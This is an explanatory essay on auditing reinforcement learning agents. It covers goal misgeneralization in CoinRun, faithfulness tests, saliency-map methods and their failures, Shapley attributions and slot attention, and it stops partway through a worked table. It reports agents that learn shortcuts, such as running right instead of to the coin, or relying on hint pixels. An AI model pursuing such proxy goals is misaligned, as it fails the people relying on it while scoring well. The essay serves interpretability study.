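# Do relational and object-centric architectures make reinforcement learning agents easier to audit?

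## What an audit of a learning agent has to find out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts in, such as a video game or a simulated warehouse, is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward, which the designers have set up so that a high total means the agent has done its job well. The agent's policy is the function that turns its observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

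The usual formalism is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in state s, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t.

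In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. For Atari 2600 games, the field's most common test bed, a standard network takes the last four frames of the screen as input and outputs a score for each joystick move. The layers in between apply small learned filters across the whole image. Such a network is flat, meaning that its internal state has no built-in division into objects such as a ball or a paddle.

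Some researchers build this division into the agent's architecture. An object-centric architecture holds a separate representation for each object in the scene, and a relational architecture computes interactions between pairs of entities with one shared function. The designers often say that these agents are easier to inspect. We can judge that claim only if we know what an inspection is for.

### Why a high score is not enough

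CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the far right, and the agents became good at reaching the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same outcome from a replication.

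Training scores could not have revealed the problem. Two policies that choose the same actions in every state visited in training collect the same reward there, even if they would act differently elsewhere, and on the training levels "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same path. Even the failed test did not establish which rule the agent had learned. An agent that ends up at the far right may be heading right or heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments before they could favour "move right". In a maze task, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, although the reward function alone gave no reason to expect it to follow colour rather than shape.

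Once someone knew which correlation to break, a small change to the training levels could fix the problem. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of the levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, and in the replication, scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. The auditor's job is to find out which correlation to break. An audit here means an inspection meant to establish what a policy's actions depend on and whether it will still behave as intended when conditions change.

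A shortcut is a cue that works during training only because it is correlated with what the task is about, and Atari agents rely heavily on shortcuts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made familiar games easier. They stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a highway, and disabled the deadly monkeys and coconuts in Kangaroo. Every type of agent they tested on 17 games lost a significant part of its score over the set of variations, while the 128 human players in an online study adapted far better. Agents that decide from a list of objects lost least, about 20 percent. This is encouraging for structured designs, but coping better with change does not by itself make an agent easier to audit, and a 20 percent loss on a simplified game is still a failure that an auditor would want to foresee.

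### What the auditor asks

Someone auditing the CoinRun agent would want to know which things its action depends on, such as the coin, the far wall, the enemies or the agent's own position. They would also want to know the rule by which the action depends on those things, and what happens to the action when they change, especially in ways that never came up in training.

A correct list of the things an agent uses does not reveal the rule it follows to choose an action. Blüml and colleagues make this complaint about importance maps, which mark the regions of the screen that most affect a network's output. The maps help to locate the decisive regions but don't show the reasoning that leads from them to an action. Knowing the rule would also settle the question about change, because an auditor could work out the action for any altered scene. Without knowing the rule, an auditor can still use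 an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the game state, the input or the internal representation to see whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts.

Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to explicitly expose a shortcut in the usual opaque agents. Their collection has more than 224 variations across 33 games. Someone had to think of each variation and implement it by overwriting the game's memory, and no such collection covers everything that could change. If structure helps an audit, much of the benefit probably comes from giving an auditor who can read the policy some idea which alteration to try first.

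### Faithful, plausible, usable

An explanation of a policy helps an auditor only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the policy's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They were writing about language processing, but the same distinction applies to reinforcement learning agents.

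Faithfulness splits into two tests. An explanation is sufficient if it fixes the output on its own, whatever happens to the rest of the input, and necessary if changing it changes the output. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, put numbers on both for programs that classify graphs, that is, sets of nodes joined by edges. Let R be the part of the input offered as the explanation, and let p be the probability that a random change flips the output. For sufficiency, the tester leaves R alone and changes what lies outside it:

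Suf(R) = exp(−p)

The value is 1 if the output never flips. For necessity, the tester changes R and leaves the rest alone:

Nec(R) = 1 − exp(−p)

Necessity is 0 if the output never flips. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency, so an explanation with no necessity scores 0 however sufficient it is. For a policy, the output is the action.

An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary, even in very simple cases. Azzolin and colleagues take a classifier that answers whether a graph has any edge at all, and apply it to a triangle. Any single edge is sufficient for the answer "yes", but its necessity is zero because the other two edges remain when it is removed. The same problem would arise for a game-playing agent that jumps whenever an enemy is close. If two enemies are nearby, "it jumped because of the enemy on the left" is sufficient, but removing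 that enemy changes nothing. A full account has to mention both enemies. Azzolin and colleagues also show that, in general, faithful explanations can be prohibitively large and intractable to find, so short ones usually involve a compromise.

The result of a test also depends heavily on which changes the tester samples. Suppose the CoinRun agent's behavior is explained as "it runs to the coin". Anyone who watched the training levels would find this highly plausible, and a tester who drew changes only from those levels would see nothing wrong, because the coin and the wall always move together there. Fidelity has the same problem. It is a common measure for explanations that can themselves make decisions, such as a small decision tree, and it counts how often the explanation and the original model agree. A tree that headed for the coin would agree with the trained agent all through training.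 If the tester moves the coin away from the wall, however, the agent mostly keeps going right, which shows that the explanation is wrong.

The explanation "it runs to the coin" is mostly, but not entirely, false. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with an imaginary one that could not see the coin and would touch it only by accident. The real agents missed the coin somewhat less often than the imaginary one would, even after training with the coin always at the end. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree for a related reason. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always disagree on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and would rather know for which models, and in which region of inputs, an explanation is faithful enough to use.

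Usability is also a separate property. An explanation is usable if people do their task better with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Conversely, a printout of every weight in a network, together with the arithmetic, is perfectly faithful but wouldn't help people do their task.

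User approval therefore cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it.

### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

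*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies methods by when the explanation arises. Post hoc methods explain a trained policy without changing it. For example, post hoc attribution scores how much each part of the input affects the output, and a saliency map displays those scores over the image. Intrinsic methods make the policy itself interpretable, for example by expressing it as a set of rules. *TREX* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes intrinsic methods as restricting the model to structures that people naturally understand, such as decision trees and short programs.

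A flat network goes from state to action in one opaque step. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) breaks that step into stages. An extractor turns the frames into a list of objects with properties such as class, position, size and colour. A fixed set of functions computes relations such as distance and speed from the list, and a decision tree then picks the action from these quantities. The design is a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named quantities through which all information must pass before the decision. An auditor can inspect each stage, and can also remove a concept and retrain the agent without it.

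If the tree itself chooses the action, anyone reading it sees the computation that made the choice. But this applies only to the readable parts of the agent. In most of their experiments, Delfosse and colleagues used an existing tool to supply the list of objects, so the agent did not learn to detect them itself. The tree was also produced by distillation, which means training a simpler model to copy a network's policy. In this case, a small neural network had learned the task first. Reading the tree can therefore explain how it chooses actions, but not why the network settled on those choices.

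Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post hoc ones. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights some parts of the input more than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### Where the structured designs came from

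Relational reinforcement learning, which dates from the late 1990s, combined trial-and-error learning with logic programming. Its original purpose was to help agents generalize, not to make them easier to audit. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) summarize the core idea in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* as writing states, actions and policies in a logical language with variables. In a world of toy blocks, for example, above(S, A, B) means that block A is above block B in state S, and the same predicate applies to blocks C and D. The agent could then use what it learned about one arrangement in others, including larger ones.

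*An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) applies a similar idea to the environment. Its main example is a taxi that fetches and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid. In an ordinary decision process, a wall is a property of particular squares, so the agent has to discover each wall separately. Diuk and colleagues instead define classes of object (taxi, passenger, destination, wall) and relations between them, such as touchN(taxi, wall), which is true when a wall is directly north of the taxi. The agent can then learn about all 26 walls by bumping into one of them.

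Their learning algorithm records each situation as a string of seven true-or-false terms. If the taxi moves one square east from both 1001001 and 1000001, the algorithm merges the strings into 100\*001, where the star marks a term that turned out not to matter, in this case whether a wall touches the taxi on the west. An auditor could read the merged string to learn what driving east does, but not when the agent will choose to drive east, because the objects and relations structure the agent's model of the world and not its decision rule.

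Graph networks brought the same ingredients into deep learning. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define an entity as an element with attributes, a relation as a property between entities, and a rule as a function that maps entities and relations to others. They illustrate the computation with planets. If xᵢ holds the position, velocity and mass of planet i, its next state is

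xᵢ′ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Here g could compute the force that planet j exerts on planet i, and f the movement caused by the summed forces. A graph network learns both functions. The planets are its nodes, and the vector that g produces for one edge is called a message. Because the network applies the same g to every pair, it can handle a different number of planets without new parameters.

Battaglia and colleagues' 2018 paper is mostly about generalization. They give interpretability a short paragraph, writing that the behaviour of graph networks "tends to be more interpretable" because their entities often correspond to things people understand, and leave the matter to future work. They also concede that a network that uses image features as entities may not be working with the true objects in the scene, and that no method available at the time could reliably extract discrete entities from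 raw sensory data. In the same year, Zambaldi and colleagues already listed interpretability among the gains of their agent, along with efficiency and generalization.

### Three choices that need not go together

A designer can decide separately whether to divide the scene into objects, whether to compute relations explicitly, and whether to restrict the decision rule to something a person can read. Discussions of "structured" agents tend to conflate these decisions. The agent of Zambaldi and colleagues computes relations explicitly but does neither of the other two. It relates all pairs of entities, but the entities are cells of an image grid, each of which may cover part of an object or no object at all, and an ordinary neural network turns the result into an action.

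| Design | Separate objects | Explicit relations | Readable decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat convolutional network | No | No | No |
| Diuk and colleagues | Yes, in classes the designer defines | Yes, true-or-false relations | No, only the model of the world is readable |
| Zambaldi and colleagues | No, grid cells | Yes, through learned attention | No |
| Delfosse and colleagues, before distillation | Yes | Yes, through fixed functions | No |
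| Delfosse and colleagues, after distillation | Yes | Yes, through fixed functions | Yes, a decision tree |

Each choice helps with a different part of the audit. Dividing the scene into objects gives the auditor a set of things the action might depend on, which can be moved or deleted in an intervention, but the division does not show which of them matter. Explicit relations narrow down how objects might combine, though the messages a network learns to pass between them are still vectors of unnamed numbers. Only a readable decision rule directly shows how the agent chooses an action, and any errors in extracting objects and relations from the pixels carry over into it. For example, if the extractor has labelled a piece of background "enemy", a decision tree that branches on the distance to the enemy will be easy to read but misleading.

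## What saliency maps show about a flat network

A flat network doesn't give an auditor a list of objects to inspect, so auditors usually measure how strongly each part of the screen affects the network's scores for possible actions. Saliency maps show these measurements, and researchers have made them for game-playing agents since about 2015. The maps can direct an auditor to a suspicious part of the screen, but people have often inferred an agent's whole strategy from them without enough evidence.

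### Three ways to compute a map

The oldest kind uses gradients. Many agents estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a on screen s. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe the gradient map as a straight-line approximation around the current screen s₀:

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

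The vector w has one entry per pixel, the rate at which Q changes as that pixel gets brighter. The saliency map plots these entries. Many papers call this Jacobian saliency, because a full table of such derivatives is called a Jacobian.

Gradient maps are quick to compute and precisely defined, but they tend to look like scattered noise. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, attribute this to the changes that a gradient describes, which usually lead to images the game could not produce. For example, a ball moves as a whole, and no single pixel gets slightly brighter on its own. Some variants compute the scores at a coarse internal layer and enlarge the result to the size of the screen. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, calculate that the enlargement shifts the highlights away from the objects they belong to.

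Greydanus and colleagues proposed a perturbation map instead, which blurs one patch of the screen at a time and records how much the output changes. For a frame I and a point (i, j), the altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a soft-edged spot centred on (i, j) with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The altered frame is therefore blurry near the point and sharp everywhere else. The score of the point is

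S(i, j) = ½ ‖πᵤ(I) − πᵤ(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

where πᵤ is the list of logits, the raw numbers that the network computes for the actions before converting them into probabilities. Earlier frames stay as they were. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues computed the score only at every fifth pixel in each direction and filled in the rest. They preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and a colour of its own, and the network might react to those. If the blur falls on the ball in Pong, the policy merely becomes less certain where the ball is.

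The third kind is the object map of Iyer and colleagues. They find objects by template matching, which means sliding a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen until it fits. They then paint over one object with the background colour, giving a new screen sₒ, and compute

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

A positive w marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the estimated value of the chosen action, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. This object-level map is much easier to read than a pixel-level one. However, the list of objects comes from the researchers' templates, and the network may not divide the scene the same way.

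### Opposite policies with the same map

The saliency score of Greydanus and colleagues measures the size of a change in the agent's output, but not its direction. Suppose the ball is on the right, and one policy moves towards it while another moves away. If the ball is blurred, neither policy prefers left or right, so both can get the same score for the ball.

| Policy | Logits (left, right) with a sharp ball | Logits with a blurred ball | Difference | Score S |
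|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the ball | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (−1, +1) | ½(1 + 1) = 1 |
| Moves away from the ball | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (+1, −1) | ½(1 + 1) = 1 |

Saliency maps for a policy that catches the ball and a policy that dodges it show the same bright spot on the ball. An auditor who saw only the maps couldn't tell the two policies apart.

The object map keeps the sign, but the sign doesn't always distinguish the two policies. If we treat the numbers in the table as action values, the first policy chooses "right" and the second chooses "left". In each case the chosen action is worth 2 with the ball and 1 without it, so w is +1 for both. The scores differ only if the auditor computes them for one fixed action. For "right", the ball contributes +1 under the first policy and −1 under the second. Even then, the score describes a single frame, so it doesn't show whether the first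 policy would follow the ball to the left side of the screen or goes right whenever a ball is visible.

### What researchers have concluded from maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made claims about agents based on saliency maps, 46 claims in all. Every claim relied on reading the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. Of the 46 claims, 40 (87 percent) also included a proposed explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 (7 percent) came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

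One of the three concerned Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for oxygen. Images generated from the network suggested that the agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. The researchers then let the agent play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. In another case, maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route. The researchers put an extra pellet right next to the route, and the agent passed without eating it.

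The remaining claims were untested and may still be true, though some would be hard to test at all. One paper explained a saliency map of Seaquest by saying that the agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would refute this. They recommend writing every such claim in a fixed form: certain things are salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Researchers can then derive a prediction from each part and check it.

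### Changing the pixels and changing the game

To check the predictions, Atrey and colleagues changed the game's internal state rather than the finished frame. An Atari game stores a state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and uses it to draw each frame that the network receives. A saliency method alters the frame after the game has drawn it, so the altered frame may not match any possible state. The network was never trained on frames with a half-blurred ball, so its output on them may mean little.

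Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion because it changes the pixels but not the game state or its meaning. If the experimenter instead edits the state and lets the game draw the new frame, the picture always follows the game's own drawing rules. Some of these edits preserve the concept under test, such as mirroring a scene across a line of symmetry. Others are "fat-handed", a term from the study of causation for an intervention that unintentionally changes something else that matters. Teleporting the player to a new position, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. Painting out a whole object falls between distorting the pixels and editing the state, because the result sometimes looks like a frame the game could have drawn.

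The team used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers adjust every part of the game state. They trained agents on two games with one learning algorithm and computed gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps.

Atrey and colleagues first tested Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top and score quickly. Saliency maps highlight this tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, they reasoned, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel wherever it goes. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. In further frames they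 mirrored the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. The original saliency pattern did not reappear around the tunnel in either mirrored scene.

This rules out the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but it does not show that the maps were unfaithful. A network might respond to tunnels in one part of the wall and ignore them elsewhere. Each map would then be accurate, and only people's interpretation of it would be wrong.

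The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to choose its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each change. They checked whether the score's saliency departed from normal when the agent's reward did.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object map | Correlation, perturbation map |
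|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The gradient map did slightly better, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.29 for the last three changes. Three of the four object-map correlations are statistically significant according to the paper's table, although only one is according to its text. All four are weak, and even the strongest, 0.274, corresponds to less than 8 percent of the variation. The agent played clearly worse when the score changed randomly or kept returning to zero, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. So the map correctly showed that the score display mattered to this agent, but did not help predict which changes to the display would make it play worse.

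In the third test, enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, as expected if the agent had learned to avoid them. On the object map, the correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames varied from −0.298 for one enemy to 0.119 for another. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

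The perturbation map shows even more clearly why the researchers intervened. In ordinary play, nearer enemies scored higher on it, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies. After the researchers moved the enemies, only one weak correlation in that direction remained significant, at −0.126. Someone watching the video would have seen the original pattern but could not have learned from it that distance was mostly not what made the enemies salient. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot be trusted to explain an agent's behaviour without further experiments.

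### A planted cue that viewers found

The best evidence in favour of saliency maps comes from an experiment with a known right answer. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari games. The pixels encoded a strong expert agent's most probable move for one group of agents and were random for a control group. Both groups learned to predict the expert's moves, and all the agents reached or exceeded human baseline scores. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the difference was clear on the perturbation maps in all three games, because the agents with real hints relied on the hint pixels.

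They then showed videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, to 31 university students. The students first watched without maps and then with them, and said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Agent relying on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. When asked what the first agent mainly used to make its decisions, 67.7 percent said the ball after watching the plain video, and the same share said the hint pixels after seeing the maps.

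For an audit this is a success, because the maps exposed a shortcut that neither the score nor the behaviour had revealed. But the conditions were favourable. The cue sat alone in a fixed place where nothing relevant to the game ever appeared, so a bright spot there could only point to the cue. In the CoinRun training levels, by contrast, a blur a few pixels wide could easily cover parts of both the coin and the wall. The study also had no group that watched the plain video twice, so some students may have changed their minds only because they had a second look. Even after seeing the maps, 13 of the 31 did not pick the control agent.

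Maps have also helped to find faults that nobody planted. Greydanus and colleagues noticed from the maps that several of their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents did not seem to track the ghosts. They then checked the reward and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps this way, to raise suspicions that researchers can confirm by other means.

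### Testing the maps themselves

Before building a hypothesis on a saliency map, an auditor can test how far to trust it with a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. If the map hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the check to five perturbation methods, using 1,000 states from each of four games. Most methods passed. The main exception was the map of Greydanus and colleagues, which depended little on the weights of the output layer, even though that layer has the greatest influence on which action the agent chooses. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but measuring the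 change in the output for the chosen action alone, rather than for all the actions together, made the map depend far more strongly on the output layer. The fault therefore came from pooling the actions, which also gives opposite policies identical maps.

Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test. It starts from a fully obscured frame and uncovers the pixels in order of saliency, about 1.2 percent of the frame at a time. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a map of random numbers provides a baseline.

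The results depended heavily on how the testers obscured the frame. SARFA, a method that concentrates on the chosen action and tries to filter out effects on other actions, scored 1.70 on Ms. Pac-Man when the hidden pixels were black, against 0.06 for random maps. When random noise covered the hidden pixels, SARFA scored −0.74 and random maps −0.22. A version of SARFA that used noise to compute the map did well in the noise test (1.12) but fell to about the level of random maps in the black one. In the noise test on Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every standard method at identifying what favoured the chosen action. No method did well in every test. A map of this type shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of damage to the picture, and the auditor has to decide whether that kind of damage matters.

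These tests are still fragile. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that the outcome can change with the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and the output the tester measures. It also cites an experiment on image classifiers in which researchers removed the most salient features and retrained the models. Several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking.

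Adebayo and colleagues argued that guided backpropagation, a popular gradient method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, acts like an edge detector and partly redraws the input whatever the network has learned. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) rejects this for game-playing agents. Its best evidence came by accident, during the development of an agent for Seaquest. The agent scored 3,000 points or more, and its score gave no sign of a fault, but the maps showed strong, chaotic gradients in the branch of the network that estimates how good the current state is. Rosynski and colleagues traced these to two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging two branches, and their finished agent reached 9,521 points. A pure edge detector could not have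 revealed a wiring fault, so the maps do carry some information about the network, but this is far from showing that they rank the objects on the screen correctly.

Some apparent support for saliency maps shows that they are plausible, not that they are faithful. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared perturbation maps of Atari agents with a model of where expert human players look. The average correlation rose from 0.170 for untrained networks to 0.320 after training, and agents that scored better had more human-like maps. Agents trained from different random starting points also had very similar maps, with a correlation of 0.924. The method is evidently repeatable, but an agent can depend on things that no expert would look at, and an audit most needs to find those dependencies. Even untrained networks produced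 maps that partly resembled human gaze, because they reacted to conspicuous features of the picture.

### Newer attribution methods

Recent methods try to fix specific faults in the older maps. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents VisionMask, which trains a second network to draw a mask for each possible action while the agent stays frozen. Training favors a mask if the agent still picks the action when it sees only the unmasked part, if the agent is indifferent between actions when it sees only the rest, and if the unmasked part is small. The first two conditions correspond to sufficiency and necessity.

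Zuo and colleagues tested faithfulness in six environments, including Super Mario Bros and a driving simulator. They measured how often the agent chose the same action from the masked frame as from the full one, and ran insertion tests and deletion tests, which remove the most salient pixels first. In Super Mario Bros, the agent chose the same action 95.9 percent of the time with their mask, compared with 16.9 percent for both SARFA and the map of Greydanus and colleagues. In the driving simulator, the results were nearly equal, at 98.1 percent for their mask and 97.6 percent for SARFA. They also removed what the mask had highlighted in individual cases. When they erased a carnivorous plant in front of Mario, for example, the agent switched from moving left to jumping right.

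These figures make VisionMask look somewhat better than it is. It is trained to do nearly what the tests measure, whereas the older maps score one patch at a time and were never meant to work as masks. The choice of filler matters here too. VisionMask scored 67.5 percent on insertion in Super Mario Bros when the game's background colour replaced the hidden pixels, and 51.7 percent when black did. Zuo and colleagues also report that over 89 percent of responses in a survey of 63 people called the maps helpful, but this is evidence only that the maps are plausible.

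Another line of work uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and divide a team's winnings among its players. For an agent, the players are the features of the state, such as the position of each enemy. If v(C) is the policy's output when only the features in the set C are known, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets C that leave out i. In words, it is the average difference that feature i makes when it joins the others in every possible order.

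The Shapley value helps when either of two causes would be enough on its own. Suppose the agent that jumps whenever an enemy is close has one enemy on each side. An object map would give both enemies a score of zero, because the agent still jumps when either one is removed. For the Shapley value, let v be 1 if the agent jumps and 0 otherwise. Adding the left enemy changes v by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its average share is ½, as is the right enemy's.

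The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training a model to estimate the shares for the agent's actions and for the associated outcomes and predictions. Defining v(C) is a more basic problem, because a policy has no defined output for a state with missing features. *ReShap* (2026) warns that blanking out features creates states unlike any in training and makes the attributions unreliable. Atrey and colleagues raised the same objection to blurring pixels. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses a version of v that accounts for correlations between features, so that the values substituted for missing features are consistent with the known ones.

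That solution has a serious drawback for someone looking for shortcuts. Suppose the CoinRun agent responds only to the far wall. We can set v to 0 when nothing is known and to 1 when the wall's position is known. In the original training levels, the coin's position reveals the wall's, so v is also 1 when only the coin's position is known. The formula then gives the coin and the wall ½ each, although the network ignores the coin. The coin would correctly get 0 if the two could vary independently, but that calculation requires levels in which the coin is away from the wall.

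Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the kind of test that Atrey and colleagues asked for. They add up the saliency of each object's pixels, track these totals during training, and then change the game to check whether the agent's behaviour is consistent with them. Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output's score among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels.

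In Breakout, the researchers trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, learn to estimate action values from stored experience, and in those agents the bricks received about 60 percent of the total saliency. In agents trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly, the bricks received about 20 percent. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost their entire score at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Similar changes to the score display and the upper wall, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Gradient maps, smoothed gradient maps and perturbation maps also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. QR-DQN had earned about as many points as A2C and PPO, so the score alone would not have revealed the weakness.

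In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, that ball kept some of the saliency throughout training. In 100 follow-up trials per agent, where the agent could reach only one ball, the agents sometimes went for the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences.

The totals still don't show how an agent uses the bricks or the ball, and a PPO agent that copes with recoloured bricks may fail under some other change. Beylier and colleagues also note that someone has to label the objects in each frame before the method can compute totals, and that the choice of labels can bias the result. They add that a total for each object can hide relations, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle or the speed of the ball, which don't belong to the pixels of any one object.

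## How a scene is divided into objects, and where the division fails

The saliency totals that Beylier and colleagues computed for bricks and balls required someone to label the objects in every frame. An object-centric agent already divides the scene into objects, so an auditor can start from the agent's own list. The auditor's conclusions about "the ball" or "the enemy" then depend on where that list came from. It can come from a network trained without labels, which groups the image into slots; a detector trained on labelled pictures, which can name what it finds; or, in a video game, a program that reads the objects from the game's memory.

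### How slot attention works

A slot is one of a fixed number of vectors that compete to represent parts of a scene, ideally one object each. The standard way to fill the slots is slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020).

A convolutional network first turns the image into feature vectors x₁ to x_N, one per patch, and adds each patch's position. The slots s₁ to s_K start as random draws from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns. All slots share the same weights, so any slot can represent any object.

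Each round compares every patch with every slot. Learned linear maps k and q convert both to vectors of length D, and a scaled dot product measures how well they match:

Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

A softmax turns these numbers into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

Slot attention normalizes each patch's attention weights across the slots, so the weights add up to 1 and one slot can take a larger share of a patch only if others take less. Ordinary attention normalizes across the patches instead, so two slots can both concentrate on the same object, such as a ball.

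Each slot then takes a weighted mean of the patches, using a third learned map v:

uⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ), where wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₗ aₗⱼ

A gated recurrent unit, a small network that controls how much old content to keep, combines uⱼ with the slot's previous value. Locatello and colleagues repeated the whole round three times.

Suppose an image has three patches, each with one feature, its colour on a scale from −2 (blue) to 2 (red). Two patches show a red ball and one shows a blue paddle. The two slots start at 0.5 and −0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let D be 1 and let k, q and v leave the numbers unchanged.

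| Patch | Feature | Dot products (slot 1, slot 2) | Shares | Weights in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, middle | 2 | 1, −1 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.09 |
| Ball, edge | 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.42, 0.21 |
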